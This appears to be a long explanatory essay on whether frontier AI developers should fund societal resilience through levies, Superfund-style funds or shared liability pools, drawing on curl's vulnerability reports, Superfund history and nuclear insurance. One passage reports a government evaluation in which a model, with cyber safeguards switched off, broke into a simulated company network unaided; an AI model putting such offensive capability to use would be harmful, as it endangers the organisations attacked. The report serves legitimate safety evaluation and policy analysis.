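# Making AI developers pay for societal resilience: levies, polluter-pays funds and liability pools

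## What is being charged for, and who pays now

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their models can find security flaws in software, write code to exploit them and help with laboratory biology. People who had no part in building the models now spend time and money guarding against misuse of these abilities, and several proposals would move some of the expense onto the developers. Some would impose a levy, a compulsory charge on a defined group, usually for a stated purpose. Others are modelled on Superfund, the US programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste sites. A third group is modelled on the US nuclear industry, where plant operators share the damages from an accident at any one plant. Other people would leave the matter to voluntary grants or the taxpayer.

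### Forty-five reports to curl

The cost is easiest to see in free software. curl is a program and code library that moves data across the internet. Apple and Microsoft ship it with their operating systems, and thousands of Windows applications use the library. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, works on it full time and has some paying support customers, but volunteers do much of the work on such projects.

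In late October 2026 a curl maintainer enrolled the project in a service that Anthropic runs to scan important free software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. On 5 November an automated email reported 45 such vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers reviewed all 45 and confirmed five, all of low severity. Thirty-six were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the weakness it warned of. Some reports came with a usable patch, but more often someone had to read through a long text and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote.

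This was a mild case. curl had asked for the scan, and the repairs make the software better. Stenberg also thought that if Anthropic had not found the flaws, somebody else with a capable model probably would have. But the work fell on the maintainers, who had by then confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May, Stenberg (2026) had described in *The pressure* a load the team had never known and a feeling of obligation to fix what they had shipped. Reports were coming in at four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). Other projects were in the same position. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in free software and knew of 97 patches (Openwall, 2026).

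Users also do some of the work. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and neighbouring posts that a large US power company asked the curl team to upgrade an old copy of the library that a scanner had found on its Windows system. The team could not help because an unidentified application had installed the file, and only that application's developer could safely replace it. The power company had to identify the application on its own.

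### The defences and their present payers

Software repair is one part of societal resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines societal resilience as a society's capacity to resist the harms of general-purpose AI, absorb those that get through, recover, and adapt so that later ones do less damage. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps society resist, because it makes an attack less likely. Splitting a hospital's network into isolated parts helps the hospital absorb an intrusion and keep working. Offline backups help it recover, and incident reporting helps other institutions adapt.

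| Defence | What it involves | Who ordinarily pays |
|---|---|---|
| Software patching | Checking reports, writing repairs, installing them | Maintainers, software companies, every organisation that installs the repair |
| Protection of hospitals and utilities | Stronger logins, divided networks, offline backups | The hospitals and utilities |
| DNA synthesis screening | Checking orders for dangerous sequences and customers for legitimacy | Companies that make DNA to order |
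| Outbreak detection | Networks that spot an unusual pathogen early | Public health agencies |
| Incident response | Teams and procedures that restore service after an attack | Victims, their insurers, governments |

Developers and governments already help fund some resilience measures, but Bengio and colleagues judged the known sums small compared with investment in AI itself. They also found little concrete evidence that most such measures work against AI-related harms in particular.

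The burden is uneven. Large vendors have staff for this work. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, for example, mentions a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with over five times the usual number of patches. Volunteer projects have far less spare capacity, as Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) points out. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts free-software projects, estimates that a single report may take hours or days to evaluate, even when it describes no real vulnerability.

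Developers try to prevent harm through controls on the model itself. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that these controls cannot remove the risk entirely, partly because users can make a model more capable after its release by giving it tools or more computing time. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) made resilience a separate research priority, arguing that rising misuse had exposed gaps in prevention.

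A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows how fast the need for resilience can change. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, December 2026). The quickest run took under five and a half hours and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had not planted a route into the network, but it had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result does not describe the version on public sale. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that organisations must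 reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Those organisations, as the potential victims, will bear the expense of following that advice.

### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. The price of access to a model has to cover the developer's spending on chips, electricity and salaries, but nobody bills the developer for the days that maintainers spend on a batch of reports, or for a hospital's new backup system. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) apply the idea to models that make cyberattacks easier. Victims and institutions bear most of the resulting costs, which include direct losses, legal burdens, insurance and stronger security, and the developer does not fully count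 these costs when it decides what to release and to whom. They extend the argument to catastrophic risk, where society pays for precautions even if the catastrophe never happens.

Externalities can also be benefits. A model that helps an attacker find a flaw can also help a defender find it first, which makes people who never bought the model safer. In principle, a charge should reflect the balance of harms and benefits, which Bengio and colleagues regard as uncertain.

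Another difficulty, which would exist without AI, is that some resilience measures are public goods. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A repaired version of curl comes close to a pure example, and so does an early warning of an epidemic. Each beneficiary can wait for another to pay. Stenberg reports that Apple has shipped curl for 25 years without sponsoring the project or becoming a customer, as it is entitled to do. When the maintainers took a break from vulnerability reports in July 2026, they promised to keep serving paying customers. That gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. Bengio and colleagues write that each party tends to invest too little in resilience because the benefits are diffuse. A hospital has more reason to pay for its own backups, since it gets much of the benefit.

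These two problems need different remedies. A charge on developers might correct their incentives without funding curl, because, as Faivre and Cen note, tax revenue does not automatically go to the people harmed or to prevention unless the law earmarks it. A government could also pay for every defence in the table out of general taxation without changing developers' incentives.

People also disagree about how much of the cost belongs to AI. The Atlantic Council cites Heartbleed and Log4Shell, flaws in free software components that alarmed the whole industry in 2014 and 2021, as examples of how one defect in a shared part can cause trouble everywhere. Neither needed a frontier model. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, attributed the present danger to weaknesses that organisations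 had tolerated for too long and that AI can now uncover at scale. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. If that is right, part of the cost comes from maintenance that software companies and their customers put off for years, and AI developers could fairly object to paying all of it.

### Three aims that one charge seldom serves

People who want AI developers to pay may have any of three goals. The first is to change how developers behave, for instance by getting them to screen customers or delay a release. The usual tool for this is a corrective charge, equal to the harm done by one more unit of an activity. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. The second goal is cost recovery, which repays money spent on a problem whether or not anyone's conduct changes. The third is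 to compensate victims.

A hypothetical developer shows how these differ. With no charge, it sells 1,000 blocks of model use a year at a price that just covers its costs. It passes any charge on to buyers, and each $100 per block reduces annual sales by one block, so at a charge of *t* dollars per block it sells 1,000 − *t*/100 blocks. Outsiders bear two costs. Defenders spend $24 million a year on patching and screening, and would spend the same at any of the sales levels below. Each block also adds $20,000 of expected harm that the defences fail to stop.

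| Charge per block | Blocks sold | Revenue | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $0 | $20 million |
| $20,000 | 800 | $16 million | $16 million |
| $40,000 | 600 | $24 million | $12 million |

The corrective charge is $20,000 per block, equal to the harm a block does. Buyers who value a block at less than its price plus that harm stop buying. But the charge raises only $16 million, $8 million less than the defenders spent. To recover the full $24 million, the government must charge $40,000 per block, which prevents the sale of 200 blocks to buyers who would have paid for the harm and still come out ahead. A flat annual fee of $24 million avoids that waste, but it gives the developer no incentive to change its behaviour, because it owes the same sum whether it sells to 600 customers or 1,000, and whether they are careful or reckless.

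Now suppose the $16 million of expected harm comes from one attack every ten years, costing $160 million. Ten years of saved revenue from the corrective charge would just cover the victims' losses and leave nothing for the defences. If the attack came in the second year, the account would hold $32 million. If better defences halved the harm per block, the corrective charge should fall to $10,000, which would reduce its revenue to $9 million, while the defenders' expenses would stay the same.

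Real harm is harder to price, because it depends less on the number of blocks than on who uses them and what safeguards are in place. A developer that builds a better misuse filter still pays the same charge per block. Faivre and Cen divide the purposes of an AI tax a little differently, into correction, redistribution and money for oversight. They accept that one tax can have several purposes, but the choice of purpose shapes the rest of the design, including the base (the measured quantity from which the government calculates the charge) and the rate.

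### Paying before harm and paying after it

Developers pay a levy whether or not anything has gone wrong. It can fund defences while they are still useful, and the collector does not have to prove that a particular model caused a particular loss. Its weakness is that someone must guess the right amount in advance.

Under liability, by contrast, a court makes the responsible party pay after harm has happened. The payment is based on actual losses, and a developer that expects to pay has reason to take care beforehand. But the victim must show who caused the loss, which is hard when an attacker has used several models or hidden which one they used. Liability would also do little for curl's maintainers, because nobody had attacked them and their burden was the work of prevention.

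For the largest harms, a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable, so the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters it. A developer with $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage creates an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Victims can collect at most $10 billion, so the developer's expected liability is $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm, however strict the law is. Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap, as can a liability pool, in which the companies of an industry jointly cover damages that one of them causes. Some pools use retrospective premiums, which members commit to in advance but pay only after an accident.

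### Four positions

Supporters of the polluter-pays approach think developers should cover the costs their models impose on others, through a levy or a fund that pays for protection. Supporters of a liability pool want developers to share responsibility for catastrophes too large for any one of them to pay for. Others favour voluntary contributions, arguing that developers can act faster and better by making grants, giving defenders early access to new models, and providing usage credits, which are prepaid use of their own models instead of cash. Supporters of public funding argue that resilience is a public good, like flood defence, and that general taxation should pay for it.

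Some of the disagreement is about whether to charge for computing power, revenue or something else, and at what rate. Cause is also disputed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, which it linked largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resale of access. It is not obvious which developer should pay for such an attack. There is also disagreement about how people will behave once developers pay: whether the money will reach a project like curl, whether a developer that has paid will feel freer to take risks, whether its contributions will soften its critics and regulators, and whether a safety body funded by industry can still publish findings that hurt its funders.

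## The polluter-pays position: developers should cover the costs their models impose

Developers earn money from frontier models and decide how to build and release them. A hospital that rebuilds its network because AI has given attackers better tools had no say in those decisions and gets none of the revenue. On the polluter-pays view, developers should pay for the hospital's protection, as a chemical company should pay to keep its waste out of a town's water.

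The argument is partly about fairness and partly about who can reduce the danger most cheaply. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on a filter that stops its model from helping intruders, and hospitals would have to spend an extra $20 million on security without it. The filter would save society $15 million overall, but the developer would be $5 million worse off, so it may not install it. If the developer had to cover the hospitals' $20 million, it would install the filter to avoid the larger bill. The charge creates this incentive only if it falls when the developer takes more care.

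A practical argument for charging frontier developers is that a government can bill a handful of them far more easily than thousands of hospitals can negotiate with them. The maintainers of curl also can't recover the cost of their extra work by raising the price, because curl is free.

### The case for taxing AI

The fullest treatment of the idea as tax policy is Faivre and Cen's July 2026 paper. They describe how a corrective tax can lead a developer to do less of the taxed activity, switch to a less harmful method, or raise its prices so that customers buy less. Switching helps only if the new method does less harm overall and does not merely escape the tax.

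A tax can also pay for oversight. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, with up to $10 million for the centre that evaluates frontier models. Faivre and Cen think a tax on the industry could provide steadier money than yearly appropriations, and they point out that tobacco companies already pay fees that help fund their own regulation. The third purpose, redistribution, moves money to the people who bear the costs. Their precedent is a tobacco tax that California voters approved in 2016, part of which funds prevention lessons in schools. Paying curl's maintainers would serve this purpose.

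They also think a tax would be quicker to set up than most regulation, because tax offices, auditors and accountants already exist, while AI auditing is still new. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation.

Faivre and Cen class both cyber misuse and catastrophic risk as externalities, since developers keep the gains while other people, including future generations in the case of a catastrophe, bear the costs. They add that developers benefit from advertising how powerful their models are, and they count the public fear this feeds as another cost. For releases that can't be undone, such as unrestricted access to a frontier model without safeguards, they would rather charge for development than for use.

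Nobody can calculate the right rate for a polluter-pays tax on AI misuse, because nobody can forecast which abilities attackers will exploit. The expected harm is uncertain until misuse happens, and for catastrophes both the probability and the damage are speculative. A government would have to tax some proxy for harm, and developers can reorganise to stay just below any threshold based on a model's size. For large models with both good and bad uses, Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on profits above an ordinary level. It would reach the companies that gain most, and no one would have to trace an attack. They accept that it would ignore the difference between harmful and beneficial uses and would not charge developers for each additional harm. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the strongest case is for targeted taxes on specific harms. For cyberattacks and catastrophes, the profit tax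 would raise money but do little to make developers more careful.

### How Superfund works

A polluter-pays fund collects money from those responsible for a hazard and spends it on clean-up or protection. People who propose one most often have in mind Superfund, which Congress created in 1980. Decades of industry had contaminated thousands of US sites, some of them before environmental regulation. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) made polluters liable for their own sites and taxed industry to pay for sites where no polluter could.

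The process begins when a state agency or a member of the public reports a site to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA scores the danger and puts the worst sites on a national priorities list. The EPA or a responsible company then studies the contamination and compares remedies. The EPA chooses one, and the physical cleanup begins. The companies that may have to pay include the site's present and former owners and operators, the producers of the waste and the firms that transported it, according to *Superfund* (2015) by the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

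The liability is strict, so the government does not have to prove that a company was careless. It is also retroactive, so a company can owe money for waste it dumped legally in the 1960s. Where several companies used one site, the government can often demand the whole cost from any one of them.

At an "orphan" site, every company responsible has disappeared or lacks the money to pay. There the Superfund trust fund can pay, and the state contributes to the longer clean-ups. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) sets out the three taxes that originally supplied most of the money, at the rates in force when they ended:

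- 9.7 cents a barrel on crude oil and imported petroleum products
- between 22 cents and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, plus a tax on imported products made from them
- 0.12% of a corporation's taxable income above $2 million a year, under a special definition of income

Congress reasoned that oil and chemicals were common sources of contamination. But the income tax applied to large corporations whether or not they handled anything hazardous. The three taxes raised about $13.5 billion from 1981 to 1998, according to GAO.

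Superfund's taxes therefore follow a looser version of "polluter pays" than its liability rules do. At the 16.4 cents a barrel that Congress set for 2023, a refinery taking in 100,000 barrels a day would owe about $6 million a year even if it had never spilled any oil. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics object to taxing companies that haven't polluted, and add that a company subject to both the tax and liability may pay more than the cost of its own pollution. Supporters reply that some polluters will be bankrupt by the time cleanup costs are due, so they should contribute while they still have money.

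### What happened when the taxes lapsed

The Superfund taxes expired at the end of 1995. The fund spent its remaining balance over the next several years and had no uncommitted money left by the end of fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues* (2005). CBS News reported GAO figures on who paid in the meantime, and CHEJ, an environmental campaign group, quotes GAO's annual counts of completed work.

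| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from the industry taxes | $2.019 billion (1993) | $7 million (2002) | CBS News |
| General taxpayers' contribution | $283 million (1993) | $676 million (2002) | CBS News |
| Uncommitted balance of the fund | $3.8 billion (1996) | Zero (end of fiscal 2003) | Congressional Research Service |
| Annual appropriations, in 2013 dollars | About $2 billion (fiscal 1999) | About $1.1 billion (fiscal 2013) | GAO |
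| Clean-up projects completed in the year | 116 (1999) | 73 (2013) | CHEJ |
| Sites where all construction finished in the year | 80 (1999) | 13 (2013) | CHEJ |

The lapse clearly shifted costs from industry to the public, but it is harder to say how much it slowed the clean-ups. GAO found in 2010 that a shortage of money had delayed some of them. *Superfund Underfunded*, by Environment America, another campaign group, counts 34 construction projects that did not begin in fiscal 2020 for that reason. But completions might well have fallen even with the taxes in place. Spending was already falling while the fund still had money, and in those years the EPA could spend only what Congress appropriated, whatever the fund's balance. The easier work may also have come first. GAO reported in 2009 that construction was complete at about 70% of nonfederal sites by fiscal 2007, and that the remaining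 sites might be harder and more expensive to clean up.

Congress brought two of the three taxes back. The chemicals tax returned in July 2022 at double its old rates and runs until the end of 2031. The oil tax returned in January 2023 with no end date, and its rate rises with inflation. The EPA can also now spend the previous year's tax receipts without waiting for another appropriation (EPA, 2025). It started new clean-up projects at 22 sites in fiscal 2023.

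Superfund tax receipts have fallen short of forecasts, even though the taxes are charged on barrels and tons, which are much easier to count than anything in AI. For fiscal 2024 the government first expected about $2.5 billion and later cut its estimate to $1.2 billion. For fiscal 2025 the EPA expected about $2.2 billion, but the quarterly figures in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* add up to roughly $1.6 billion. In E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall*, Susan Bodine, a former head of the EPA's waste office, plays down the shortfall, saying the programme was holding more money than it spent, with $5.5 billion uncommitted in fiscal 2024. The oil tax is also politically insecure. *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax* (Borst, 2026) reports that in February Republicans in both chambers reintroduced a bill to repeal it.

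### Charging for past emissions

Vermont and New York applied the Superfund idea to climate change in 2024. Their laws make large fossil fuel companies pay towards flood protection, better drainage and other ways of adapting to a warmer climate. Like Superfund's liability rules, they cover past conduct that was legal at the time and do not require proof of fault.

Vermont's law covers companies whose production and refining led to more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2024. New York uses a similar threshold for emissions between 2000 and 2024. It counts them worldwide, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026). Both laws also count the emissions from customers burning a company's fuel toward the company's total.

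New York fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years, and officials would divide it among the companies in proportion to their emissions. A company with 4% of the covered emissions would owe $3 billion, or $120 million a year. Vermont set no total in advance, so its officials must first work out what the emissions have cost the state. A lawyer defending Vermont's law called it a "one-time financial assessment", according to VermontBiz's *Judge hears arguments in first court challenge to climate superfund law* (2026).

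New York has so far lost in court. On 31 August 2026, federal judge Brenda Sannes struck down its law in a case brought by 22 states and several industry associations (Sidley, *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act*, 2026). New York had argued that it was raising money for damage at home, not regulating pollution elsewhere. Sannes held that the law imposed strict liability for global emissions and that the federal Clean Air Act barred states from doing so (Holland & Knight, 2026). She also held that charging foreign producers would intrude on the federal government's authority over foreign affairs. A second federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, ruled against the law on 23 September (Jones, *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*, 2026). New York is appealing both decisions.

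Two challenges to Vermont's law were still awaiting a ruling in early September, about five months after the hearing. Sannes's decision does not bind the Vermont court, but the appeals court precedent she relied on does, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*. The Supreme Court may affect both states' laws when it rules on a related case from Boulder, Colorado. It heard the case on 5 October and is likely to take several months to issue an opinion, according to KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026).

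These rulings are a weaker precedent against an AI fund than they look. Their main ground, preemption by the Clean Air Act, would not carry over directly because Congress has passed no equivalent law for frontier models. The foreign affairs ground might apply if a state tried to bill a Chinese developer. A levy enacted by Congress, like the original Superfund taxes, would avoid both problems. The New York decision also left open some questions that would matter for AI. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) notes that Sannes did not reach the remaining constitutional arguments.

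### Frazier's AI Superfund

Before either state's law had reached court, *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposed applying Vermont's approach to AI. Frazier, a legal scholar, argues that because developers can hold back a model that is likely to help attackers, those who release one knowing the risk should contribute to the recovery when harm occurs.

In Frazier's example, cyberattacks increase noticeably over five years, and advances in AI account for a meaningful fraction of them. The developers of the models involved would then have to repay part of the public money spent on recovery. Frazier would also charge large companies that replace workers with AI too quickly, to help pay for unemployment support and retraining.

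Frazier's support for the scheme depends on someone being able to trace a meaningful share of the attacks to AI, which Frazier calls "a big assumption". The scheme also needs a fair and accurate way to set each company's share. Frazier leaves the details open and advises lawmakers to watch Vermont to learn which designs survive in court. Frazier warned that Vermont's law might face claims that it punished companies for conduct that had been legal and denied them due process.

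Frazier thought that dividing the bill might be easier than people expected, because a few companies dominated the market. That looks less likely two years later, now that British officials link the rise in AI-assisted attacks largely to cheap open models and resold access. The example also covers only recovery after an attack, so it would leave out preventive work like that of curl's maintainers. Vermont's law pays for preparation as well as repair, and an AI fund could do the same.

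### How well the comparison with pollution holds

The climate laws can divide a bill because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. AI has no such unit, since a thousand pages of a model's output might all be school essays or might include one working attack on a power company.

Advocates can reply that Superfund's taxes never measured pollution either. Congress taxed industries by the barrel and the ton because they had created much of the problem, and the money still paid for clean-ups. This is a good answer if the aim is to recover costs, but it doesn't support the argument about the $5 million filter. If a levy doesn't depend on the harm a developer causes, installing the filter won't reduce what the developer pays. Faivre and Cen would allow credits for developers that meet safety standards, which would restore some of the incentive, but they warn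 that companies may learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk.

A second difference is that a criminal must choose to use an AI model for harm, whereas chemicals leaking from a dump poison a well without anyone else deciding to do harm. The climate laws are a closer match, since they charge producers for emissions from fuel that their customers burn. But nearly all of those customers burn the fuel, which is its intended use, while few customers of an AI company ever attack anyone.

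Frazier answers by comparing developers with carmakers. A carmaker is not liable for a crash that is solely the driver's fault, but it is responsible for a defective car, in some cases even to people outside it. Frazier argues that a developer should not deploy a model it cannot make resistant to serious misuse. But it is hard to say what counts as a defect in a model. Security teams pay for the ability to find flaws in programs, and thieves can use the same ability. Faivre and Cen say that preventing every harmful use is impossible. If they are right, a strict reading of Frazier's rule would keep every frontier model off the market. A milder reading, which would blame developers only when they neglect sensible precautions, is easier to defend. But that is ordinary negligence, without the strict liability that makes Superfund distinctive.

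Advocates have a better reply when they compare cyberattacks to orphan sites. An attacker is often abroad, unidentified or unable to pay, but somebody still has to restore the hospital's computers, just as somebody has to clean up an abandoned dump. The cost then falls either on companies that profited from the technology or on a public that had less to do with it. Advocates can argue this without calling the model defective or proving which one the attacker used. The argument supports a tax on the industry more than a claim against one developer.

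The third difference poses the most difficulty for the polluter-pays position, and Frazier does not address it. A model that helps attackers can also help defenders, whereas toxic waste does not help clean up other waste. If a new model added $60 million to the losses from cyberattacks but prevented $50 million of other losses, because volunteers used it to repair software that everyone shares, the net harm to outsiders would be $10 million. A corrective charge should be based on that net amount. If the model prevented $70 million of losses, the same reasoning would justify a subsidy.

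Advocates reply that the people harmed are not the people who benefit. Repairs that saved a bank do not help a hospital that attackers have shut down. Deducting the benefits may therefore suit a charge meant to change conduct but not one meant to compensate victims. They add that a charge could distinguish between uses, for instance by exempting access for verified security teams. This is in line with Faivre and Cen's suggestion that exemptions can protect beneficial activity. Such an exemption would require the developer to check who its customers are, a precaution the charge should encourage.

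The other reply is that defenders benefit only after someone fixes the flaws that models find. By May 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities it had disclosed in free software. Until someone writes and installs a patch, the discovery protects nobody, and another capable model may find the same flaw for an attacker. On this view, the help that models give defenders is itself a reason for a levy, because the money could pay people to fix the reported flaws.

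## The liability-pool position: developers should share liability for catastrophes

A levy can pay for software repairs before an attack, but it may leave little money for victims if a disaster happens anyway. Supporters of a liability pool focus first on those victims, and want frontier developers to share the bill for a catastrophe that any one of them causes. This would also give each developer a reason to worry about the others' mistakes.

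### Damage beyond a company's means

A developer is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the damage it caused. Because it can lose no more than it is worth, it undervalues precautions that make a disaster less likely, and it may see no value in precautions that make a disaster smaller. For example, a company worth $10 billion would lose everything in a $100 billion accident. It would still lose everything if a $50 million shutdown system limited the damage to $40 billion, so it has no financial reason to buy the system.

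In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) uses two past disasters to show how much damage an AI catastrophe could cause. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Even a developer with a stock-market value above $125 billion might be unable to pay that amount, because much of its value rests on expected future profits, and a catastrophe would put those profits in doubt at the same time as victims sought compensation.

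Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that moves staff and computing power into safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Friedman argues that each company therefore has an incentive to cut corners on safety, even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

### How the US nuclear industry shares liability

Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts that companies saw a chance of high profits, but the available insurance did not reassure them about claims larger than their resources. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps a reactor owner's liability to the public and ensures that money is available up to the cap. In exchange, owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have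 to work out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame.

The money comes in layers. The figures below are from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
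| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million. The owners would then owe about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident. They pay nothing into this second layer until damage exceeds the site's insurance. The law limits the premiums to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

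The first layer costs the owners little. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies, provides it, and in 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. If damages exceed the last layer, the act commits Congress to consider further relief but does not specify where the money would come from.

The largest claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who evacuated, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The litigation ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No US accident has ever required payments from the second layer, the shared part of the system that supporters of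 AI liability pools most want to copy.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics have long called the cap an unjustified subsidy, because it protects the industry from the full cost of its worst accidents and makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits, at little cost to taxpayers. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) agrees with the supporters and finds no adequate alternative. But it concerns the department's own contractors, for whom the federal government ultimately pays the damages.

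The critics' best evidence is the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion and the Japanese government had to step in. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar US accident, with three reactors at one site releasing radiation, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Victims would have to ask Congress to cover damage above that limit.

The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody knows well. Suppose a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident costing $50 billion more than the cap. The expected harm above the cap would be $50,000 a year, a small fraction of the insurance premium. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected harm would be $5 million a year, more than four times the premium.

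It also depends on what the cap replaces. Suppose a utility worth $10 billion owns a single reactor and causes $16 billion of damage. Without the act, victims could collect at most $10 billion and the utility would be ruined. With the act, the pool could pay them in full, and the utility would lose its reactor and owe about $166 million as its share of the second layer. Victims could recover more, but the owner would have much less at stake. Designers of an AI pool face the same trade-off, and the two most developed proposals handle it differently.

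### Trout's capped liability and compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes the closest copy of the nuclear system. The proposal would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

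Developers' liability for these events would be strict, like a polluter's under Superfund. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not from, say, the hospital or bank using the model. Exclusivity reduces litigation. It also helps insurers, because the same accident cannot produce claims under the policies of a dozen companies.

Finally, liability would be capped. Trout accepts that a cap might appear to encourage carelessness, but points out that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay. A legal cap set well above what a developer could probably pay, combined with a duty to insure up to it, would therefore put more money at stake than there is now. Without a cap, premiums would be unaffordable. Trout also doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less. The $200 billion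 figure is Trout's judgement and isn't based on measurement.

The duty to insure guarantees payment and could also make a catastrophe less likely. The developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. A distant, uncertain lawsuit will not correct its mistake, but an insurance bill due this year might, because the insurer makes its own estimate of the risk. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, model how accidents could happen, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Insurers often neglect such work because competitors benefit from it without paying. But the risks here are so large that insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money, as they do for nuclear plants, and a single pool would have no competitors to benefit from its work.

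Insurers may not want this business. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them withdrawing. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to about $300 million, and Trout's $200 billion is more than 600 times that.

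The history of cyber insurance also suggests caution about relying on insurers as regulators. CSIS notes that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed the means to verify customers' security, which would have let them reduce the risk as well as price it. Trout would answer that a nuclear-style pool, unlike cyber insurers, does not compete for customers. That is plausible, but it depends on the pool forming.

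### Friedman's shared residual liability

Friedman would require a frontier developer that causes a catastrophe to pay for as much of the damage as it can, and the other frontier developers to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies cover the obligations of a member that fails.

Each company's share would depend on its estimated risk, which a formula would calculate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If a developer caused $50 billion of damage and could pay only $20 billion, the other companies would owe the remaining $30 billion. A company that accounts for 40% of the estimated risk among them would owe $12 billion, and one that accounts for 10% would owe $3 billion.

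The main purpose of sharing liability is to make the companies monitor each other. A developer that could owe $12 billion for a rival's accident has reason to press that rival for outside audits and to share any tool that makes models safer. Companies might sign safety agreements, or they might set up a mutual insurer with lower premiums for careful members, as large US law firms have done. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust rules, in case a court mistakes them for collusion. The best argument for having developers monitor each other is that they know more about their models than any regulator and can act faster.

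The formula's weakness is that computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. To reward care, the formula would need some measure of safety practices, and someone would have to check it.

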